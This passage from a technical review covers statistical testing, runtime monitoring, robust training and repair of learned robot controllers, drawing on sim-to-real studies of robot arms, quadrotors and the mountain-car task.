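The gain for the arm was smaller, and each result took more work than the table shows. In each pair of scores for the diffusion policy, the physical score is one object's average over five runs, so 60 pairs took 300 physical runs. The simulated score is an average over 100 runs. If the 700 further objects were also simulated 100 times each, it took 70,000 simulations to narrow the interval by 14%.

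When Badithela and colleagues left out the most difficult of π0's four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated results fell to −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. A tester can therefore run a few dozen pairs of real and simulated trials and calculate the correlation before running thousands of simulations. In the four-position test, which used up to 50,000 simulated objects drawn with repeats, adding more stopped helping after about 5,000. *Beyond Binary Success* describes a hybrid protocol with a similar limit, set by how much the differences between real and simulated results vary.

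#### What the intervals assume

The proof by Badithela and colleagues assumes that the paired conditions and the additional simulated ones come from the same distribution. In their tests, they used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a public library. They filtered the library to match the real objects, but the interval's reliability depends on how close that match is.

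Luo and colleagues' intervals rely on an estimate of the variance, which can be too low in small samples. When Badithela and colleagues tested the control-variate method using one simulator in place of the real world, its intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulations. Badithela and colleagues' own method has a guarantee that holds for any number of runs.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that matching the resulting precision without simulation would have taken 38% more physical runs, but the variances they report differ by only 6%, which corresponds to about 6% more runs. The 38% comes from comparing 200 runs with 145, which leaves out the physical runs used to train the network.

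All of these methods estimate averages. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 60 or 138 pairs will almost certainly not include it, so they can't show whether the simulator reproduces the failure.

#### Ranking controllers is easier

A simulator can rank controllers correctly while getting their success rates badly wrong. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes from real ones, compared three models on two tasks:

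| Model | Stacking dishes, real (%) | Stacking dishes, simulated (%) | Storing a marker, real (%) | Storing a marker, simulated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100 | 34 | 48 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 64 | 60 | 20 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

For each task, the correlation between real and simulated success rates is about 0.9, although it is calculated from only three points. This correlation is across different models, whereas the methods above need a correlation across individual runs of one model. A high correlation across models helps a team choose a model, but it does not show that simulation will narrow the interval for that model's success rate.

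#### Using a simulator without exact pairs

Sometimes the physical runs come from an older controller or another city and have no matching simulations. *X4Val* (2026) learns a predictor from such unpaired data and uses it in a control-variate estimate.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulations to set the weight of each physical run before it takes place. The paper proves that the weighted average has a lower expected squared error than a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. The bias arises when the weights are related to the outcomes, for example if runs that tend to succeed get more weight. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, a follow-up by Chen and Weng (2026), adapts the approach to produce confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the tester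 looks at the data.

### Checking the range during use

The machine can check whether it is still inside the tested range. For quantities it measures, such as starting position, speed or battery temperature, the software compares each reading with the tested bounds, after allowing for sensor error. If the tests covered an ellipsoid instead of a box, the check has to use the same ellipsoid.

A hidden parameter has to be inferred from the motion. In the mountain car, the update rule gives

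p = (new v − v + 0.0025·cos(3x))/a

If the velocity readings were exact, one step would be enough to find the car's power. If each reading can be wrong by 0.0005, the estimate from one step at full power can be wrong by 0.001, two thirds of the nominal value. After 20 steps at full power, the possible error falls to 0.00005, because the estimate depends only on the first and last readings and their combined error is divided by 20. The mountain car can wait that long, but a robot that is about to fall over may not be able to.

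More time does not always help the software estimate the dynamics. If the controller does not push, the car's motion contains no information about the engine's power. On the uphill stretch, a steeper road slows the car just as a weaker engine does, so the software needs data from several positions to distinguish them. A slow run also does not show whether a low speed limit will hold back the next, faster run.

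The software can also predict a run's outcome without estimating the hidden parameter. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) predicts from the motion so far whether the run will meet its specification. It uses earlier runs and robust conformal prediction to allow for errors in that prediction. The method still assumes a limit on how far runs in deployment differ from the earlier ones. A parameter far outside the tested range could break that assumption, and the predictions would then lose their guarantee.

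A warning is useful only if the machine has something safe to do next. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) describes a filter that switches from the normal controller to a backup. For every parameter value considered, the backup has to keep the machine within a known set of states, with a small permitted chance of failure. The filter also needs a known limit on how far the distribution can shift. For the mountain car, the backup could switch the engine off and let the car roll near the valley floor, but an aircraft has no equally simple backup.

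### What a test report should state

Readers can judge whether a result applies to a particular machine only if the report describes the test in enough detail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, notes that RoboArena, a comparison of robot controllers across seven institutions, included thousands of trials but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per controller. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), another review, recommends stating whether any paired physical trials exist, and how many.

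*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that a plain success rate needs about 100 physical runs for a confidence interval of ±10 percentage points. If the tester was free to stop early, the report should give a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary interval.

The following example is for the mountain-car controller that backs up once. The run count is illustrative.

| Item | Statement |
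|---|---|
| Controller | Backs up until the car stops, then pushes right; version and settings archived |
| Range | Power from 0.00121 to 0.00158, for motor tolerance and battery charge; start at rest on the valley floor; all other quantities nominal |
| Distribution | Uniform over the range, each run drawn independently |
| Specification | Reach position 0.45 within 350 steps; no limit on speed below the simulator's 0.07 |
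| Simulator | Continuous mountain car in Gymnasium, with the release number and the change that sets the power |
| Method | Random sampling, with the number of runs fixed in advance |
| Runs | 200 simulated, 0 physical |
| Result | No failures; failure rate at most 1.5% for this range and distribution, with 95% confidence |
| Conditions removed as impossible | None |
| Not covered | Cold weather, other starting states and goals, steeper roads, sensor errors, delay, drift during a run, errors in the simulator |

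## What to do with the failures found

A counterexample shows that a controller fails in one condition, but not what to change. The tester can start by repeating the run in the simulator and, where it is safe, on the machine. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) did this with object shapes that made robot-arm controllers fail in simulation, and the failures also occurred with real objects.

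The tester also has to find out whether the controller is at fault. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) examines this question for a neural network that drives the mountain car from rest at −0.5 and misses a 110-step deadline. The simple controller that backs up once needs about 78 steps from almost the same start, so the deadline is achievable and it makes sense to repair the network.

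### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the range or specification | The condition cannot occur, or the rule forbids harmless behaviour | A team can misuse it to make a real failure disappear |
| Restrict use | Operators can recognise and avoid the failing conditions | The machine does less, and someone has to enforce the limit |
| Retrain | A better controller with the same sensors could succeed | Training can break behaviour that worked |
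| Add adaptation | The right action depends on a hidden quantity | The controller needs time and motion to infer it |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The simpler controller has a proven region | It may not finish the task |

Suppose a search finds a failure at a power of 0.0006 for the controller that backs up once. None of the cars in the earlier example is that weak, so the tester should correct the range and record the reason. A failure at 0.0010 is real, because motor tolerance, a nearly empty battery and cold weather can together reduce the power to 0.00097.

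This controller needs a power of about 0.00106. The operator could forbid trips when cold reduces power by more than 12%, or require enough charge that the battery never reduces it by more than 6%. Either rule keeps every car above the threshold, but the margin is small, so a sensible limit would be stricter. The team could instead switch to the controller that always pushes in the direction of motion, but at a power of 0.0010 it takes about 158 steps and would still miss a deadline of 110.

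Changing the specification can also turn a success into a failure. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), a trained mountain-car controller reached the hilltop in 83.8 steps on average, but it failed when the specification also required the car to arrive no faster than 0.02.

#### Where to hand over

A handover has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover. In the unstable-tilt example, the rule u = −2x recovers from any tilt below 0.75 if the actuator's gain is between 0.75 and 1.25. At worst, the learned controller pushes the wrong way with a force of 1.25. Suppose the software checks the tilt every 0.05 units of time and hands over at 0.65. A tilt just below 0.65 can then grow to at most

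(0.65 + 1.25)·e^0.05 − 1.25 ≈ 0.747

before the next check, which is still inside the proven region. The proof therefore covers the combined system however badly the learned controller behaves, provided that the tilt sensor is accurate and the gain stays in its interval.

### Training over randomised conditions

The most common way to retrain is domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a new test condition w from a distribution p and sets up the simulator accordingly. *Physical AI* writes the objective as an average, which in the notation used here is

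maximise E[J(π, w)] over controllers π, with w drawn from p

where J(π, w) is the expected return of controller π in condition w. The result depends on p as well as on the range. As *Physical AI* notes, including the true value in the range is of little use if p gives almost no probability to values near it.

#### Rare failures in the average

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), point out that very rare failures barely lower the expected reward. In the mountain car task, for example, a car that reaches the goal after 78 steps at full power earns 92.2, and one that pushes at full power for all 999 steps without arriving earns −99.9. If one episode in 1,000 fails this way, the average reward falls by 0.19. Saving two steps of full power in every episode raises it by 0.2, so training would favor a controller that saves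 the two steps and fails once in 1,000 runs over one that does neither.

#### Caution from wide ranges

A controller that cannot identify which machine it is driving has to use commands that work on all of them. Suppose each correction changes the error x to x′ = (1 − g·k)·x, where g is the machine's gain and k is set by the controller. If most machines have a gain of 1 but a few have a gain of 3, the controller needs k below 2/3 to converge on every machine. On a machine with a gain of 1, it then leaves more than a third of the error after each step, whereas k = 1 would remove all of it in one step.

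Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, measured this effect with a model racing car. In each training episode they multiplied the car's parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and they tested each controller over 20 laps. As they widened the randomisation of friction, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less from the track. They attribute the slower laps to the controller driving cautiously because it had no memory from which to infer the dynamics. Caution cannot fully explain the results, because randomising all the parameters made the car slower than randomising friction alone and also made it stray more.

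A range that is too narrow can be worse than one that is too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow range, 0.265 m/s with the wide one and 0.201 m/s with the middle one. The best width depends on the machine and the task, so a team has to find it by testing.

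### Training on the worst cases

Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum:

maximise the smallest J(π, w) for w in W

Suppose that 5% of the machines in the correction loop have a gain of 3 and the rest have a gain of 1, and that training minimises the average squared error left after one correction. The best k is then about 0.79, which multiplies the error by about −1.36 per step on the high-gain machines, so they diverge. Minimising the worst-case error instead gives k = 0.5, which halves the error on every machine at each step. The high-gain machines now converge, but the other 95% converge more slowly than they would at k ≈ 0.79.

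Impossible conditions are also more harmful in worst-case training. If W contains a condition in which every controller fails equally badly, training cannot change the smallest return. The team therefore has to remove such conditions before training, even if it keeps them in the report.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared random and worst-case training on the robot-arm model π0. Its method repeatedly selects the kind of input disturbance that raises the training error most, but occasionally tries the others. It also adds to the commands whichever small errors raise the training error most. The table shows the average success rate (%) across the kinds of disturbance in each group.

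| Disturbance | Original π0 | Random inputs | Worst-case inputs | Worst-case inputs and commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |

Random training improved results under disturbed images but made them worse under changed surroundings and instructions. In the fairest comparison, between the two versions that disturb only the inputs, worst-case training is ahead by 9.9 percentage points.

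Most of the test disturbances resemble the training ones, so the table gives little evidence about new kinds. Guo and colleagues note that training did not include external pushes, and success under those rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. They also tested one task on a real arm, with ten trials for each of four kinds of disturbance. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials and their version in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65% and 95%.

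### Training on the counterexamples found

#### The 2021 repair method

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta changed a trained controller only near its failures:

1. Bayesian optimisation searches for failures, with a separate model for each predicate and a budget of 200 runs.
2. In each failed run, the program finds the first state where the controller's action breaks the specification.
3. A second controller trains on the failed runs, starting from states before that point. Its reward includes the value of the specification.
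4. Small training steps move the original controller towards the second one's actions in those runs.

They considered leaving the original controller unchanged and letting the second one override it in selected states, but rejected this because the original would then never learn a better way around the danger.

The table gives the number of failures that the search found. The first column is an average over 20 searches.

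| Task | Before repair | New controller, penalty for violations | New controller, counterexamples only | New controller, original runs and counterexamples | Repaired controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174.4 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80.1 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89, as printed |
| Two-legged walker | 40.6 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 40.9 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

According to the text, the search found no failures in any repaired controller, so the 89 for the pendulum is probably a copying error. On the walker, training on counterexamples alone more than tripled the number of failures. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that controllers trained this way lost the original's good behaviour and failed in new ways.

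Repairing the walker took 2.8 million training steps, compared with 8 million for a new controller trained on both kinds of run. The repair figure appears to leave out the original controller's training, so the reduction applies only to a team that already has a trained controller. The results also don't prove that no failures remain, because they rest on searches of 200 runs each that found none.

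#### Robot-arm models

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs three robot-arm models by training them on their own successful runs. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the objects' positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours. It runs the model four times in each scene and looks for scenes with many failures. A scene where all four runs fail scores zero, since it may be impossible and leaves no success to learn from. To avoid collecting copies of one failure, the search also rewards scenes that produce different activity inside the network at the first step.

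The model then trains on its shortest successful run in each difficult scene, together with a tenth of its original training data. Zhao and colleagues held out 20% of the difficult scenes for testing, and also tested on difficult scenes from random sampling and from a search that maximised failures alone. Each cell shows the success rate before and after the Q-DEG repair, in percent.

| Model | Nominal tasks | Scenes from random sampling | Scenes from failure-only search | Scenes from Q-DEG |
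|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 → 93.8 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 47.2 → 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 → 95.6 | 77.4 → 88.1 | 55.0 → 58.0 | 38.0 → 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 96.8 → 89.6 | 29.2 → 48.7 | 27.9 → 29.8 | 54.8 → 56.1 |

The two columns for the other methods are the better evidence, because Q-DEG did not generate those scenes. The gains on those scenes are large for OpenVLA-OFT but uneven for the other models, and nominal success fell in every case.

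Training on a narrow set of failures could make a controller worse. After π0-FAST trained on successes from the failure-only search, its success rate fell from 27.9% to 24.8% on unused scenes from that search and from 54.8% to 36.9% on the Q-DEG scenes.

Q-DEG discards failed runs, whereas *RedFlow* (2026) finds the weak actions in them and replaces these with better ones from similar poses at a similar stage of the task. Average success rose from 56.2% to 68.2% on LIBERO and from 56.7% to 74.7% on three real tasks. These figures measure overall success, so they do not show whether the model became more robust.

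#### What visual training leaves unrepaired

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on varied images and instructions, and their version provides a test of how far a repair spreads. Cui and colleagues call this version OFT-Plus and ran it and the original in their hardware tests.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | 0.701 | 0.867 |
| Scene camera moved | 0.590 | 0.787 |
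| Scene camera's field of view | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Wrist camera moved | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Directions of commands rotated | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Actuator gain | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Control rate | 0.661 | 0.653 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Robot base moved | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Table height | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Size of gripper pads | 0.872 | 0.874 |

Cui and colleagues write that only the turned and moved scene camera improved, with every other result within 0.02. Their figures also show a gain of 0.048 for the field of view, but the other eight results do lie within 0.02. The wrist camera did not benefit, so the improvement is narrower than "robust to camera changes" suggests. A team that finds a control-rate failure should not expect more varied images to fix it.

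### Controllers that infer the hidden dynamics

A controller with memory can avoid the conflict between safety and speed. In the correction loop with gains of 1 and 3, it can start with the cautious k = 0.5, work out the machine's gain from the first movement, and remove the remaining error in the second step, whichever machine it is on. A recurrent network, which carries internal values from one time step to the next, can learn to do something similar without an explicit formula.

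In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained such a network to fly quadrotors. They drew 1,000 sets of physical parameters, each defining a simulated quadrotor, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each one. They then trained a single student to imitate all the teachers. The student never receives the parameters, so it has to infer what matters, such as the thrust-to-weight ratio, from how the aircraft responds to its commands. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another two.

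The student network has only 2,084 parameters. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and flight computers. One had a flexible frame, which the training did not cover. Eschmann and colleagues also report that the network adapts within milliseconds, which matters because an aircraft can crash before its controller adapts. These flights show that the network can adapt to a wide range of aircraft, but not that it rarely fails on any one of them.

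Other methods keep changing the controller during use. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) updates a model of the disturbances acting on a quadrotor every three seconds and retrains the controller every five. The controller can then adapt to changes that its original training did not cover, but the network flying the quadrotor is no longer the one that passed the tests. The tester therefore has to treat the updating procedure as part of the controller and vary the flight history before each test.

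### Retesting after a repair

A repair changes weights that also control behaviour in other conditions. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) measured these side effects in the mountain car problem. They divided the starting positions and velocities into 900 regions and used a verifier to find the regions from which the car always reaches the goal in time. They also tested 100 starts in each region.

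One repair method uses simulated annealing to adjust the network's weights and improve the failed runs. A guarded version rejects any change that makes the controller fail from a tested starting state in a protected region.

| Controller | Verified regions | Regions with a failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 366 | 523 | 11 |
| Unguarded repair | 485 | 363 | 52 |
| Guarded repair | 469 | 410 | 21 |

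The unguarded repair fixed 189 failing regions but broke 29 verified ones. The guarded repair fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions and broke no verified ones. That should leave 400 failing regions, but the table shows 410. The other ten must come from the 11 undecided regions, which the method did not protect, so even the guarded repair moved some failures to other regions.

The unguarded controller has more verified regions in total, so it might suit a machine that is not yet in service. For a machine already in use, 29 newly unreliable regions could be worse than leaving more of the old failures unfixed, because operators may rely on the starts that used to work. The operator can also restrict the car to starting in the verified regions. Checking each region took about 33 minutes of processor time, or roughly 490 hours for all 900.

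After any repair, the tester can work through four checks:

1. Rerun all known counterexamples to confirm the repair. Successes here say nothing about the failure rate, because the repair targeted these conditions.
2. Repeat the nominal tests. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, this would have revealed that π0-FAST lost 7.2 percentage points.
3. Draw fresh conditions that played no part in the repair or in choosing between repaired versions, and calculate a new bound on the failure rate.
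4. Search again, with at least the original budget, against the repaired controller.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also recommends testing performance under nominal conditions and under held-out parameters, sensor conditions and delays. The new search is necessary because old counterexamples reveal only the old controller's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues collected their difficult scenes with the original models, so the repaired π0.5's 81.8% does not show how many new failures a search against the repaired model would find.

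Once a team uses fresh conditions to guide another repair, those conditions no longer provide an independent test. Drawing a new set for each round solves this, but each round gives a bad controller another chance to pass. If five successive versions each fail in 1.5% of conditions, the chance that at least one completes 200 runs without a failure is about 23%. For a team that plans up to five rounds, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of runs per round from 200 to 308 to keep the same bound on the failure rate.
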